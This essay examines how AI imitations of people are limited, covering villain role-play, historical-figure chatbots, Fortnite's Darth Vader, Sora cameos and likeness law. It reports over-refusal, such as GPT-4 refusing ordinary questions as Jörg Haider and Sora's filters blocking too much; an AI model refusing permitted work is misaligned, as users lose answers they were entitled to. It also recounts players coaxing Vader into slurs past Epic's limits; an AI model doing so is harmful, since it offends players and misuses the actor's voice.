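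The models didn't always make the villains nicer. In a scene where two scheming rulers try to outmanoeuvre each other, Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade open insults and physical threats, while GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, kept it a battle of wits. Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive bully of *Trainspotting*, was one of the easiest villains to play. Among the villains' traits, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness drew the largest penalties. A model might therefore misrepresent a calculating official by making him rant, even if it kept him just as cruel.

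Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and considerate. The explanation is plausible, and the four Claude entries, which they describe as strongly aligned, ranked between 10th and 16th of 18 at playing villains. But Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 ranked lowest, and no experiment compared the same model with and without safety training. Safety training also should not make a model avoid loyalty, yet loyal characters drew an average penalty of 3.43 even among the moral paragons, compared with 3.33 for cruel villains. Some of the difficulty may come from the characters and scenes, which differed between levels. The scores also depend on the judgement of language models, which may be unreliable for villains.

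### Historical figures made kinder than the record

The same softening can happen in imitations of real people, where it matters more because users may take the result as historical fact. For example, the Heinrich Himmler chatbot that Kozlovski questioned called the Holocaust a tragedy. But Himmler told SS generals at Posen in October 1943 that the extermination of the Jews was a glorious page in their history that would never be written. The regime described it to outsiders as "resettlement". A faithful imitation would therefore boast to some audiences and lie to others. General policy gives a model reason to avoid both, since the boast would glorify genocide and the lie would deny it, so the model expresses the regret that an ordinary assistant would.

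An imitation of a wrongdoer can express regret without softening the person. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, accepted some responsibility at Nuremberg and presented himself as penitent for years afterwards. Historians have good reason to doubt his account of what he knew, but an imitation of the older Speer that sounded sorry would be in character. Developers therefore have to check a wrongdoer's record before removing decent sentiments from the imitation.

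Questionnaires also provide some evidence. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) had seven models answer as 162 personas, most of them generic, such as "a lawyer", but some of them real political figures. On a scale from 1 to 5 for agreement with racist beliefs, personas mostly scored around 3 or less. The exceptions Luz de Araujo and Roth name all came from GPT-3.5, which scored 4.61 as Benito Mussolini, 4.32 as a generic "person with fascism ideology" and 4.08 as Adolf Hitler.

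Even the model that produced these high scores portrayed Hitler as less racist than both Mussolini and an anonymous fascist. This fits the idea that models soften notorious people, but it is weak evidence because Luz de Araujo and Roth didn't compare any answers with what the men had said. They took the racism questions from a 1986 scale designed to measure modern prejudice, and nobody knows exactly how a dictator who died in 1945 would have answered them.

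A model can also make someone seem kinder than they were without saying anything false. OpenAI's rules let a model defend Stalin's leadership by pointing to industrialisation, but they forbid praise for violent extremist agendas. An imitation of Stalin that followed both rules might talk at length about steel production and avoid defending the purges. Stalin could have said all of it, but a user would still come away with a milder picture of him than the archives support.

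A fidelity limit can block words that Stalin would never have said, such as an apology to his victims, but it can't restore the words that general policy has removed.

The model therefore has to tell the user that something is missing. OpenAI already requires something similar. When a higher-ranking instruction materially changes an answer, the model must not apply it silently in a way that misleads the user, unless the instruction is confidential. For example, if a developer has told the model to use only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, the model should say that it can't answer in miles and give the distance in kilometres. A model imitating Himmler might similarly say, "I'm stepping out of the role for this question. Himmler defended the murder of the Jews, and I won't write new speeches for him. Here is what he told SS generals in October 1943."

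This reply would annoy a playwright because it interrupts the performance, but it suits a classroom because it gives the pupil Himmler's actual position and makes clear who decided to stop. It would be much worse for the chatbot to say in Himmler's voice that he would rather not discuss the subject, because the pupil might conclude that he was ashamed of it.

### Which politicians a model agrees to play

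A model can also avoid the conflict by refusing to play the person at all. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that an early 2024 version of GPT-4 did this at rates that varied greatly between personas. They gave each persona 27 questions about attitudes such as altruism, traditionalism and racism, each in 31 different wordings, for a total of 837 prompts. GPT-4 refused 22.82% of them as Rosa Luxemburg, the Marxist revolutionary, and 97.85% as Jörg Haider, the Austrian far-right politician.

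GPT-4's stated reason for refusing was that it couldn't respond as if it were Haider "or any other real person", but it answered as Luxemburg more than three quarters of the time. The danger of the person's views doesn't explain the pattern either, because no political figure, including Hitler, had a higher refusal rate on these questions than Haider. Haider gave his opinions publicly throughout his career, so fidelity to him was not a reason to refuse.

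Averaged over all seven models and all tasks, including ordinary exam questions, the models refused 12.09% of the time when playing Hitler and 8.80% when playing Haider, the two highest rates among political figures. Luz de Araujo and Roth suggest that higher refusal rates for such people are arguably desirable, because playing them is more likely to produce something harmful. That is a fair reason for caution about what Hitler might say on race, but the benefit is harder to see when a model refuses to answer a chemistry question as Hitler or a question about altruism as Haider.

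The gap between Luxemburg and Haider may not be entirely political. GPT-4 also refused the attitude questions five times as often when playing a "black person" as when playing an "african-american person", and three times as often for a "homosexual person" as for a "gay person". Small differences in wording evidently had large effects, and each politician was tested under only one name. These models are now old, and current ones may treat politicians more evenly. Under OpenAI's later rules on role-play, many of GPT-4's refusals would count as mistakes.

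Uneven refusals matter most when users compare people. A class that questions imitations of a socialist and a nationalist might hear one side's case but get a refusal instead of the other's. A company that offers imitations of several politicians could check for this by asking each one the same questions and comparing the refusals by subject. Some differences would be justified, because only some politicians said things that general policy forbids. If a model answers a question about taxes as one politician but refuses it as another, the company should treat the refusal as a fault unless it can find an explanation in the second politician's record.

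## Limits set by the person or the estate

A company with a licence to imitate someone can ask that person, or their heirs, what the imitation may say, while a company that imitates a politician from old speeches has only the record. The scientist's heirs could say that her chatbot must never advertise for the arms industry or describe her marriage to strangers, so the company would not have to infer these rules from her letters. They could also list subjects that a detector might otherwise miss. In the earlier example, a detector that examined only the arms trade missed 11 of 20 out-of-character requests, most of them on subjects that nobody had listed.

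They could also list subjects for reasons of their own. If P is again the set of outputs that general policy allows, and L is the set that the licence allows, the chatbot may produce

P ∩ L,

the outputs that belong to both. Nothing guarantees that L matches F_i, the outputs she might really have produced. Her heirs could bar her attacks on a university that now pays them for her papers, though she would have repeated every word. They could also allow the brochure for an extra fee. An estate's limit protects her character only as far as the heirs want it to.

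### How a licence becomes an output limit

The heirs' wishes have to pass through several steps before they change what a user reads.

| Step | What it might involve for the scientist | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The heirs agree to a chatbot for schools | The company reuses her voice in a product that nobody described to them |
| List of barred words, topics and uses | "No advertising for arms companies" | The heirs don't foresee what users will ask |
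| Instructions to the model | The company adds the list to the prompt | The model gives way to a persistent user |
| Filters | A separate program checks requests and drafts | It recognises a barred word but not the same idea in other words |
| Monitoring | Staff read samples, and users report bad answers | Nobody reports the answer |
| Removal | The company corrects the chatbot and deletes the output | Copies remain on other sites |

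Barred words are the easiest part of the list to enforce, because a program can search a draft for them. But a ban on the word "missile" would also block most of her speeches against missiles. To enforce a barred topic, the company needs a model that can judge what a sentence is about. Barred uses are even harder to enforce, because a compliment to an engineer can have the same wording in a school essay and an advertisement.

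### Fortnite's Darth Vader

On May 16, 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader, the masked villain of *Star Wars*, to its online game *Fortnite*. James Earl Jones, who voiced Vader in the films, had died in 2024, but few companies that imitate the dead will have better permission than Epic had. Jones reportedly signed over the rights to his voice before he died, according to Proskauer's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back* (2025). His family also approved, saying in an announcement by Disney, which owns *Star Wars*, that Jones had thought Vader's voice inseparable from the story and had wanted fans of all ages to keep experiencing it.

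PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* reports that two models produced each of Vader's replies. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the text, and ElevenLabs' speech model, Flash v2.5, read it aloud in James Earl Jones's voice. The family's statement was about the voice, but the slurs came from the text. A speech model reads out the text it receives, so a limit on what Vader says has to act on the language model, or on the text before it reaches the speech model.

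Epic seems to have had such a limit for its AI Darth Vader. GamesRadar's *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* quotes a list from Hypex, who publishes leaks about the game. According to the list, which is not from Epic, Vader was to avoid terrorism and any sexual or romantic language, and never to say or repeat an offensive word.

Players got past the limit almost at once. In one clip, Vader told a streamer that such vulgarity did not suit her, and swore in the same reply. In another, he discussed romantic partners. PinkNews reports that players also got him to use homophobic and racist slurs, although GamesRadar could not tell whether one of the clips was edited.

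The reply about vulgarity works fairly well as an in-character refusal, since a haughty villain might well scold a player for swearing. But it also repeated an offensive word in Jones's voice, which the rules prohibited. A developer who checked only whether the model refused would have passed the reply.

Epic said it had changed the game within 30 minutes of the swearing so that it should not happen again. Posts from *Fortnite*'s account also announced a correction to another reply. That is fast, but this kind of correction addresses only answers that somebody has already noticed. Epic may have noticed these quickly because players were posting them publicly. According to Disney, Epic keeps neither audio nor transcripts of conversations with Vader, and it lets players report anything he says. Not keeping them protects the privacy of players, many of them children, but leaves Epic without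 a log to search for answers that nobody reported. The correction also did not remove the clips already on social media.

### What Vader, Jones and general policy would each rule out

The chatbot imitated the voice of Jones, a real man, but didn't present the words as his opinions, because Vader is a fictional character. Three standards could apply to a line the chatbot speaks, and they give different results.

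| Line | Would Vader say it? | Would Jones have said it? | Did the rules allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat to crush the rebels | Yes | In the part, yes | Presumably |
| A question about "skibidi toilets", an internet joke | He could not know of them | Possibly, as a joke | Apparently |
| A chat about romantic partners | Hardly, with a stranger | Unknown | No, on the leaked list |
| A racist or homophobic slur | Nothing like it in the films | Nothing suggests he would have agreed to | No |

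GamesRadar doubts that the family had imagined hearing Jones's voice ask whether skibidi toilets were "some new form of Rebel Alliance". The subject is foreign to Vader, but suspecting rebels is in character, and this may be the most faithful of the replies that players posted. A limit based on fidelity to the films would not have blocked the line, even if it was beneath Jones.

The leaked ban on discussing terrorism makes sense as protection for young players and for the companies, but it also has little to do with fidelity to the character. Vader serves a regime that destroys an inhabited planet, so he could presumably talk about terrorism at length.

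Asking what Jones would have said is ambiguous, because as an actor he spent his career saying things he didn't believe, such as threats against rebels. It is more useful to ask which lines he would have refused to record, but he has died and can no longer refuse any. If actors want a say in this after their deaths, they have to leave a list of lines or subjects they would refuse in any part, and companies have to apply it to what the imitation says as well as to the use of the voice.

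The family's consent also did not settle other people's claims. On May 19, 2025, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that employs performers for the game. The union said it supported the right of performers and their estates to control digital replicas. PinkNews reports that it objected because Epic had not bargained over replacing the living actors who used to imitate Vader's voice in games, and the complaint did not concern what Vader said.

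### Living people's limits in Sora

OpenAI's video app Sora, which opened on September 30, 2025, gave living people more direct control. Users could record their face and voice as a "cameo", which OpenAI later called a character, and choose who else could put it in videos. According to *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), they could withdraw that permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included them, even other people's drafts. OpenAI said people could set preferences for how their likeness behaved, such as always wearing a fedora.

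What a likeness said turned out to matter more than what it wore. At first, people who opened their Sora cameos to others had almost no control over how those others used them. 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits* reports that some users made cameos express political views directly opposed to their owners' own.

Five days after Sora launched, Bill Peebles, who ran it, announced that people could restrict the use of their own likeness by typing instructions, for example to keep their double out of political videos or to stop it from using a particular word. *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had expected people either to share their likeness or to keep it private. Many wanted to share it without having it say offensive things or "things that they find deeply problematic".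 Altman also said that many people had changed their minds about sharing, which is easy to accommodate while they are alive.

These restrictions don't require OpenAI to know anything about the person. If a campaigner barred political commentary, the imitation would leave out her real opinions as well as invented ones, so it would be less like her. But she can bar it because she doesn't want strangers discussing politics for her, without showing that she would never discuss it herself.

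A person can also allow things that are out of character. The influencer and boxer Jake Paul let Sora users play with his likeness. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes videos of police confronting him over a fake hit-and-run and of him causing a scene on an aeroplane. Paul reportedly posted a video of his double having a meltdown in a Starbucks, with a caption that joined in the joke. If OpenAI had imposed a fidelity limit without asking him, it would have blocked videos he enjoyed.

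The typed restrictions were instructions to a model, and Peebles said his team was still making them more robust. Sora also had filters that checked the user's request, the frames of the finished video and a transcript of its speech. A transcript check suits a ban on one word better than a ban on political commentary, since a video can show someone cheering at a rally without any dialogue.

Stricter filters caused problems too. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reports that eight days after Sora opened, following a first week full of copyrighted cartoon characters, users were complaining that they could hardly generate anything without a violation error. Most of the trouble seems to have concerned copyright rather than people's likenesses, but it still shows that a company under public pressure can go from allowing too much to refusing too much within days.

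By March 2026, people could also switch on a stricter set of limits. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says these restricted embarrassing situations and major changes to the person's appearance, and kept the person's identity "broadly consistent". OpenAI didn't define that last phrase. It sounds close to a fidelity limit, but it appears beside a rule about appearance, so it may have meant little more than that the person should remain recognisable.

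### Martin Luther King Jr. and other people's estates

The dead can't record a cameo or type restrictions for it. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's site, points out that Sora blocked public figures who had not opted in but made an exception for those who had died. This gave dead public figures less protection than living ones, even though the dead can't object.

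Users soon made Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from the police, according to WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*. In another, he made monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. On October 16, 2025, OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would stop generating him while the company strengthened its "guardrails for historical figures". OpenAI saw "strong free speech interests" in depicting such figures but thought families should ultimately have control. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reports that representatives of other estates could ask for the same treatment.

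Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate objected to disrespectful depictions, which overlap only partly with out-of-character ones. A dignified King recommending a bank, for example, would be respectful but out of character. OpenAI avoided having to judge either respect or character by blocking all depictions of him. A filter can enforce that rule far more reliably than one about what King would have said, but the block also stops a teacher from having him deliver one of his own sermons word for word.

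Allowing estates to opt out puts the work on the family, who must learn that the videos exist, work out whom to write to and have the standing to ask. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, resorted to begging people on Instagram to stop sending her AI videos of her father. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, said that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material, according to Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*. OpenAI later announced an opt-in policy for artists, performers and individuals. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that it was not immediately clear how the company would decide who counted as a historical figure.

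One family's request may also leave another family's problem unsolved. A Sora video showed King wrestling with Malcolm X, and Malcolm X's daughter, Ilyasah Shabazz, criticised the developers for it. Blocking depictions of King prevents that video but not one of Malcolm X alone, unless his estate also makes a request.

### What became of Sora's controls

OpenAI published its account of the stricter limits on March 23, 2026. A day later, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company was closing the app. The app went offline on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave September 24 as the end date for developers using the model in their own products. The company also said it would permanently delete users' data.

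The controls therefore lasted about half a year. While the app ran, people could delete videos of themselves from it, but not copies that others had downloaded and posted elsewhere. Sora marked its videos with a moving watermark, but users found ways to remove it within days of the launch.

Sora may return under another owner. In October 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* that OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a startup that would sell it to film-makers. 杨 (2026) summarised the article in Chinese in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*. Peebles was one of the startup's founders, and the two sides had not agreed terms. If the deal goes ahead, the new owner will have to decide what to do about refusals that people and estates addressed to OpenAI. A licence can cover this in advance by requiring any later owner to keep the same limits.

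### The words of Chris Pelkey

Epic and OpenAI were trying to control words that a model made up on the spot, whereas a relative wrote the script for the Pelkey video beforehand. Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey at a red light in Chandler, Arizona, in November 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter in 2025. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, collected 48 statements for the sentencing from people who had known her brother, but got stuck writing her own. She had not forgiven Horcasitas and didn't want to say that she had. But she told Kim (2025), in *After an Arizona man was shot*, that she could hear her brother forgiving him.

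So she wrote a speech for him. Her husband and a business partner used several AI tools to make a video of him giving it, from a recording about four and a half minutes long and the photograph from his funeral. The avatar first said it was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI. It then told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and added, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

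The judge, Todd Lang, said he loved it. He observed that the family had demanded the maximum sentence but had let Pelkey speak from the heart, "as you saw it", and said he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum. Lang sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had requested, according to Good Morning America.

In his last remark, Lang treats an omission from the script as evidence about Pelkey. Wales didn't write a request for the maximum sentence, so the avatar didn't make one. A man can forgive his killer and still think the killer should spend a long time in prison, and the video doesn't show whether Pelkey would have thought so.

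Horcasitas appealed. The state and the family replied that the video had clearly credited the sister's work and was no different from other videos that courts see at sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and sent the case back for a new one. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that the court found the video unreliable and found that Lang had relied on it. The court also said that the video carried "undue emotional weight", according to Gault's *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (2026).

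Labelling the video as AI had not been enough. It opened by disclosing how the family had made it, but the avatar later told the court that it was "a true representation" of who Pelkey was. A viewer could accept the disclosure and still take the opinions as Pelkey's. In 2025, Maura Grossman, a professor who studies AI in legal cases, saw no major legal or ethical problem, partly because a judge rather than a jury would watch the video. The judge's experience turned out to be a weaker safeguard than her reasoning assumed.

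Wales told Gault that "Chris' sentiment does not change", and she may be right. The court decided that the video was too unreliable to support a prison sentence, not that Pelkey would never have forgiven Horcasitas.

### What an heir knows

Wales had good evidence of her brother's general character. She said his mantra was to love God and love others, and he had gone on mission trips with his church. She also said friends and relatives agreed the video was true to him. Most developers have less evidence than this about a private individual, and a model given the same material might have written much the same speech.

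But Pelkey had never done anything like address his own killer in court. His family could say with some confidence that he believed in forgiveness, though they had much less evidence about whether he would have told Horcasitas that the two of them could have been friends.

Friends were harder to fool than strangers in Guo and colleagues' test, so an heir who reviews a chatbot's sample answers should notice some mistakes that visitors would miss. But relatives mainly know the family side of a person. The scientist's nephew may remember how she talked about her marriage but not know what she said about gyroscopes in a seminar. A former student might know that very well but hold no rights. A company that wants an accurate limit should ask both, and treat the nephew's signature as permission, not as proof of what she thought.

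### What an heir gains

One reason to trust Wales is that she wrote against her own feelings, which she would not have done if she wanted to use her brother for revenge. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that she told Fox 10 Phoenix her brother "said things that would never come out of my mouth".

But her interests were more mixed than that suggests. She was torn, Kim reports, between saying what she felt and what she thought the judge would want to hear. Her lawyer had advised her to humanise her brother, and a victim who forgives his killer is easy to sympathise with. Making the video also helped her grieve. None of this makes the speech insincere, but a sincere heir can still choose whichever of several things the person might have said helps most.

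Money can also lead an estate to approve a use that the person would have disliked. In 2018, a Super Bowl advertisement for Ram trucks used a recording of Martin Luther King Jr.'s sermon "The Drum Major Instinct", with a licence from his estate. Elsewhere in that sermon, King warns his listeners about advertisers who persuade people to buy cars to impress their neighbours, which gives good reason to think he would have disliked the advertisement.

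An heir's decision is therefore better evidence of what the person would have wanted when the heir loses money by it. If the scientist's heirs turn down the brochure and its fee, the company can be fairly sure they think she would have objected, but if they accept, their approval is weak evidence of what she would have wanted. The company could reduce this conflict of interest by having the heirs agree on which uses to bar before any advertiser makes an offer.

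### When relatives disagree

Heirs don't always agree. In 2014, Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate sued his daughter Bernice for his Nobel Peace Prize medal and travelling Bible, after her two brothers had outvoted her on selling them. Rights holders could decide what an imitation of him may say by the same kind of vote, even if the relative who lost had the better account of his views. Who holds those rights depends on the law, which differs from place to place.

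Suppose the scientist's son wants her chatbot to accept invitations from military colleges, since she liked arguing with officers. Her daughter is sure she would never have visited one. A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two heirs, and even with five it would be a poor way to establish what the scientist would have done. Giving each heir a veto would prevent the chatbot from saying things the family disputes, but a relative with a grudge could use it to remove opinions she plainly held.

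A veto makes more sense for invented words than for recorded ones. If the daughter objects to a speech the model has composed for a military college, the company loses little by withholding it. But if she objects to a letter in which her mother accepted an invitation to speak at one, she is trying to change the record. When the letters don't address a question and the children disagree about it, the chatbot could step out of the role and say so. It shouldn't refuse in the scientist's voice, because that would present the daughter's view as her mother's.

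Wales avoided this kind of dispute by consulting widely, and she advises others not to give one person or group closure while leaving someone else out. The work also made her think about her own death, and she recorded nine minutes of herself talking and laughing in case her family ever needed clear audio of her voice. Anyone who makes such a recording could also say in it what the voice must never be made to say, and which relative should decide what else it may say.

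## What the law requires of an imitation

A person who records what their voice must never say can't be sure anyone will obey. The wish is easiest to enforce as a term in a contract. Without a contract, someone who objects to an imitation has to find a law it breaks. Such a law might depend on whether the person gave permission, whether the imitation deceives people, whether someone uses it to make money, or what it says, which is what a fidelity limit restricts.

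Rothman (2026), in *Grammarly Lawsuit Shows Existing Laws Can Combat Deepfakes*, judges laws on AI fakes by whether they ensure that the person knowingly authorised the use and whether they protect the public from deception. Neither standard depends on whether the words are in character for the person. If existing law follows the same standards, a licensed imitation could lawfully say things the person would have hated, while even a faithful imitation could be unlawful without a licence.

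### Grammarly's unwitting experts

A lawsuit against Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, is a good test of that idea because it concerns imitations that consisted only of text. In August 2025, Grammarly gave subscribers paying $12 a month a tool called Expert Review. According to the complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), the tool told users that it was finding experts to review their writing, then placed short comments under experts' names beside passages of the text. Users could click to open a longer suggestion "inspired" by the expert, and click again to insert sample text. The names included the novelist Stephen King and the investigative journalist Julia Angwin. Some of the academics whose names Grammarly used were dead, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*.

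Angwin learned about the use of her name from another journalist's article, and she disliked the advice given under it just as much. Authors Alliance's *Will the Grammarly Lawsuit Show Us Yet Another Area Where Existing Law* (2026) quotes an essay in which she objected to a suggestion, under her name, to replace a factual sentence with a story about an invented person. An investigative reporter would be very unlikely to give this advice, which she called a deception that could end a journalist's career.

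On March 11, 2026, she filed a proposed class action on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name Grammarly had used in this way without consent. Grammarly withdrew the tool the same month and said it would redesign it to give experts "real control over how they want to be represented".

The complaint mentions that Angwin might disagree entirely with the advice, but her legal claims don't depend on that disagreement. To win a right of publicity claim under California's common law, she has to show that Grammarly used her identity, that it did so to its own advantage, that she had not consented, and that she was injured. Authors Alliance, which represents writers who want their work widely read, thinks she has a good chance on all four. Terrible advice could help her prove the injury because it may harm her reputation, but she could also base the injury on the fee Grammarly never paid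 her.

Angwin's case depends on permission and commercial use, and the out-of-character advice is mostly irrelevant to it. She would still have a claim if every comment had been exactly what she would have written, because Grammarly would still have sold her name without asking. If she had signed a licence, the same bad comments would give her no publicity claim, and her only remedy would be whatever the licence promised about quality.

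No court has yet reported a decision on her claims. The case is before Judge John Koeltl in New York, and Law360's case page, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), still showed only the filing in June 2026. The most useful ruling so far comes from another judge in the same court, in a case about cloned voices.

### The right of publicity

The law behind Angwin's suit is more than a century old. A flour company had printed Abigail Roberson's portrait on its posters without her consent, and in 1902 New York's highest court rejected her claim. The decision was unpopular, and the state legislature soon passed a statute to reverse it. Section 50 of New York's Civil Rights Law now forbids using the "name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice of any living person" for advertising or trade without written consent. Section 51 lets the person sue. Rothman notes that nearly every state offers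 some similar protection, and that most extend it to ordinary people as well as celebrities.

Since a name is enough, the right can cover a chatbot that only writes. A company that sold advice under a living columnist's name could violate it without copying her face or voice. But Rothman argues that free-speech law should continue to allow writing in another person's style where nobody is confused about who wrote or endorsed it. A user who asks for an anonymous paragraph with the columnist's short sentences and dry jokes probably doesn't violate the right.

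The leading case on imitation is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). An advertising agency working for Ford asked Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial, and her manager declined. The agency then hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as she could. A federal appeals court allowed Midler to sue. Her refusal was good evidence that she would never have sung in the commercial, but her claim rested on the agency taking her identity without consent, and the quality of the imitation made her case stronger.

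A fidelity limit would therefore not protect a company from a publicity claim. It could even increase the risk, since people are more likely to recognise a person in a chatbot that never says anything out of character.

The recent ruling on voices in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025) follows the same logic. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage had sold recordings for $1,200 and $400 to people who turned out to work for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic narration. The buyers had promised Lehrman that the recordings were for internal research and Sage that they were test scripts. The actors say they later recognised Lehrman's voice on a podcast and discovered that Lovo was offering their voices to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". A Lovo co-founder had advertised that customers could make a cloned voice say anything, "even if that person has never actually said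 that before in their life".

Judge Oetken dismissed most of the federal claims but let the publicity claims under New York law go ahead. The law firm Fredrikson (2025) adds that he thought a recent state provision on digital replicas could plausibly apply to a cloned voice with no image. At that stage he had to assume the actors' allegations were true, so they still have to prove them. Their publicity claims don't depend on what Kyle Snow said, so the clone would have been just as unauthorised if it had read only scripts Lehrman would gladly have recorded.

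Their contract claims also survived, and these are more relevant to a fidelity limit. The promises were short messages on Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers, but Oetken found that they could form a binding agreement about how Lovo would use the recordings. The scientist's heirs could impose "no advertising for arms companies" in much the same way, perhaps by email before they hand over her letters. A court would then enforce the limit because the company had agreed to it, without deciding whether it matched her character.

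The right of publicity has wide exceptions for news and comment. *Media Law* (Gutterman, 2026) describes a New York court rejecting a mother and son's claim over photographs of them in a news story. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that another New York judge dismissed a suit by the parents of two toddlers over a video of the children that a supporter of Donald Trump had turned into a political joke about "fake news". Journalism and satire also make money, so profit alone doesn't make a use the kind of trade that section 50 restricts. A comedian who portrayed a living pacifist enthusiastically praising missiles could usually rely on the same exceptions.

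### False endorsement

Under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, a person can sue if the use of their identity is likely to make consumers think that they endorse or approve of a product. The film director Woody Allen won on this basis in *Allen v. National Video* (1985), against a chain of video shops that had advertised with a lookalike. Oetken explains that the person needn't be a celebrity, but enough people must recognise them for confusion to be likely. He also cites cases about Bruce Lee's face on T-shirts and Marilyn Monroe's on glassware, which show that the companies that own a dead star's rights can sometimes sue too. Rothman thinks Angwin should have added a Lanham Act claim.

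The confusion is usually about approval. If the scientist's heirs license the weapons maker's brochure, readers would be right to think her estate approved it, so a false endorsement claim by the estate would make no sense.

The advertising rules of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, are stricter about content. Its guides require endorsements to reflect the endorser's honest opinions. An advertiser may keep using an expert's or celebrity's endorsement only while it has good reason to believe that the person still holds the views expressed. A brochure that presented the three warm sentences as the scientist's opinion would have trouble meeting that standard, even if her heirs had sold the right to use her name, because the opinion has to be her own.

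This is the clearest exception to the idea that the law is mainly about permission, but it is a narrow one. The guides explain how the FTC applies a general ban on deceptive advertising and are not a statute. They apply to advertising, not to chatbots in general, and the weapons maker could largely avoid the problem by not attributing the sentences to her.

### Defamation and false light

What an imitation says does matter in defamation law. A statement is defamatory if it makes a false claim of fact about a person and damages their reputation, and an invented quotation can do both. In the 1980s, the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued *The New Yorker* over a profile that quoted him as saying, among other things, that eminent colleagues had treated him like an "intellectual gigolo". He denied saying it. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court accepted that a made-up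 quotation can injure someone by attributing to them an attitude they don't hold. It also ruled that changing a speaker's words does not count as a deliberate falsehood unless it materially changes the meaning. Masson eventually lost before a jury.

The decision distinguishes wording from meaning, much as a sensible fidelity limit would. But a court applying it compares the quotation with what the person said, while a fidelity limit compares it with what the person would have said, so the two tests can reach different results. An invented quotation that is perfectly in character is still false if the publisher presents it as genuine, and an out-of-character remark isn't defamatory if it harms nobody's reputation.

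A brochure that attributes invented praise for missiles to a living pacifist could well be defamatory, because her colleagues might think she had betrayed her principles. If she were a public figure, she would also have to prove that the publisher knew the quotation was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Clearly labeling the quotation as invented would probably defeat her claim, since the publisher would no longer be presenting it as something she said.

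Parody can go much further. In 1983, the magazine *Hustler* printed a fake advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. A jury decided that nobody could reasonably take it as fact, and in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the damages Falwell had won for emotional distress. It helped the magazine that the words were so out of character that readers could see at once he had never said them. A polite, believable sentence about a weapons maker's engineering is therefore legally riskier than an absurd one about loving bombs.

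Some states also recognise a claim called false light, which covers publicity that gives a highly offensive false impression of someone, even if it doesn't damage their reputation. New York has no separate claim of this kind, but its highest court reached a similar result under the state's privacy statute in 1967, when it ruled for the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn. A children's biography had flattered him, but it invented dialogue and thoughts for him and made his war record more heroic than it was. New York's courts have since read the statute more narrowly. Several states reject false light altogether, partly because it restricts speech that does little measurable harm.

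Neither claim generally protects the dead in the United States. A family can sue for defamation only if the statement also defames one of its living members. The claims that would let a court examine words attributed to the invented scientist therefore ended when she died, but in many states her heirs would have inherited the right to sell her name and voice.

### State laws on digital replicas

Since 2020, several states have passed laws aimed at realistic computer-made voices and likenesses. Permission is central to nearly all of them, and most of their new provisions don't cover text-only imitations.

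| Statute | What it restricts | Does it cover text under a person's name? | How long it lasts after death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) | Unauthorised use of a name, photograph, voice or likeness, and tools made mainly to copy people without permission | Yes, if the name helps to sell something | 10 years, then for as long as commercial use continues |
| California's AB 2602 (2024) | Contracts that let a replica do a person's work | No | It concerns work by living people |
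| California's AB 1836 (2024) | Unauthorised replicas of the dead in films, programmes and sound recordings | No, but an older part of the same law protects names in advertising | 70 years |
| New York's section 50-f (2020) | Unauthorised commercial use of a dead person's identity, and replicas of dead performers | Yes, in advertising and merchandise | 40 years |

Tennessee's law protects a "voice" whether it is the person's own or a simulation. It also has a section for record labels that have contracts with artists, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). An artist's label can therefore help enforce the right, but neither the artist nor the label has to show that the imitation misrepresented the artist's views.

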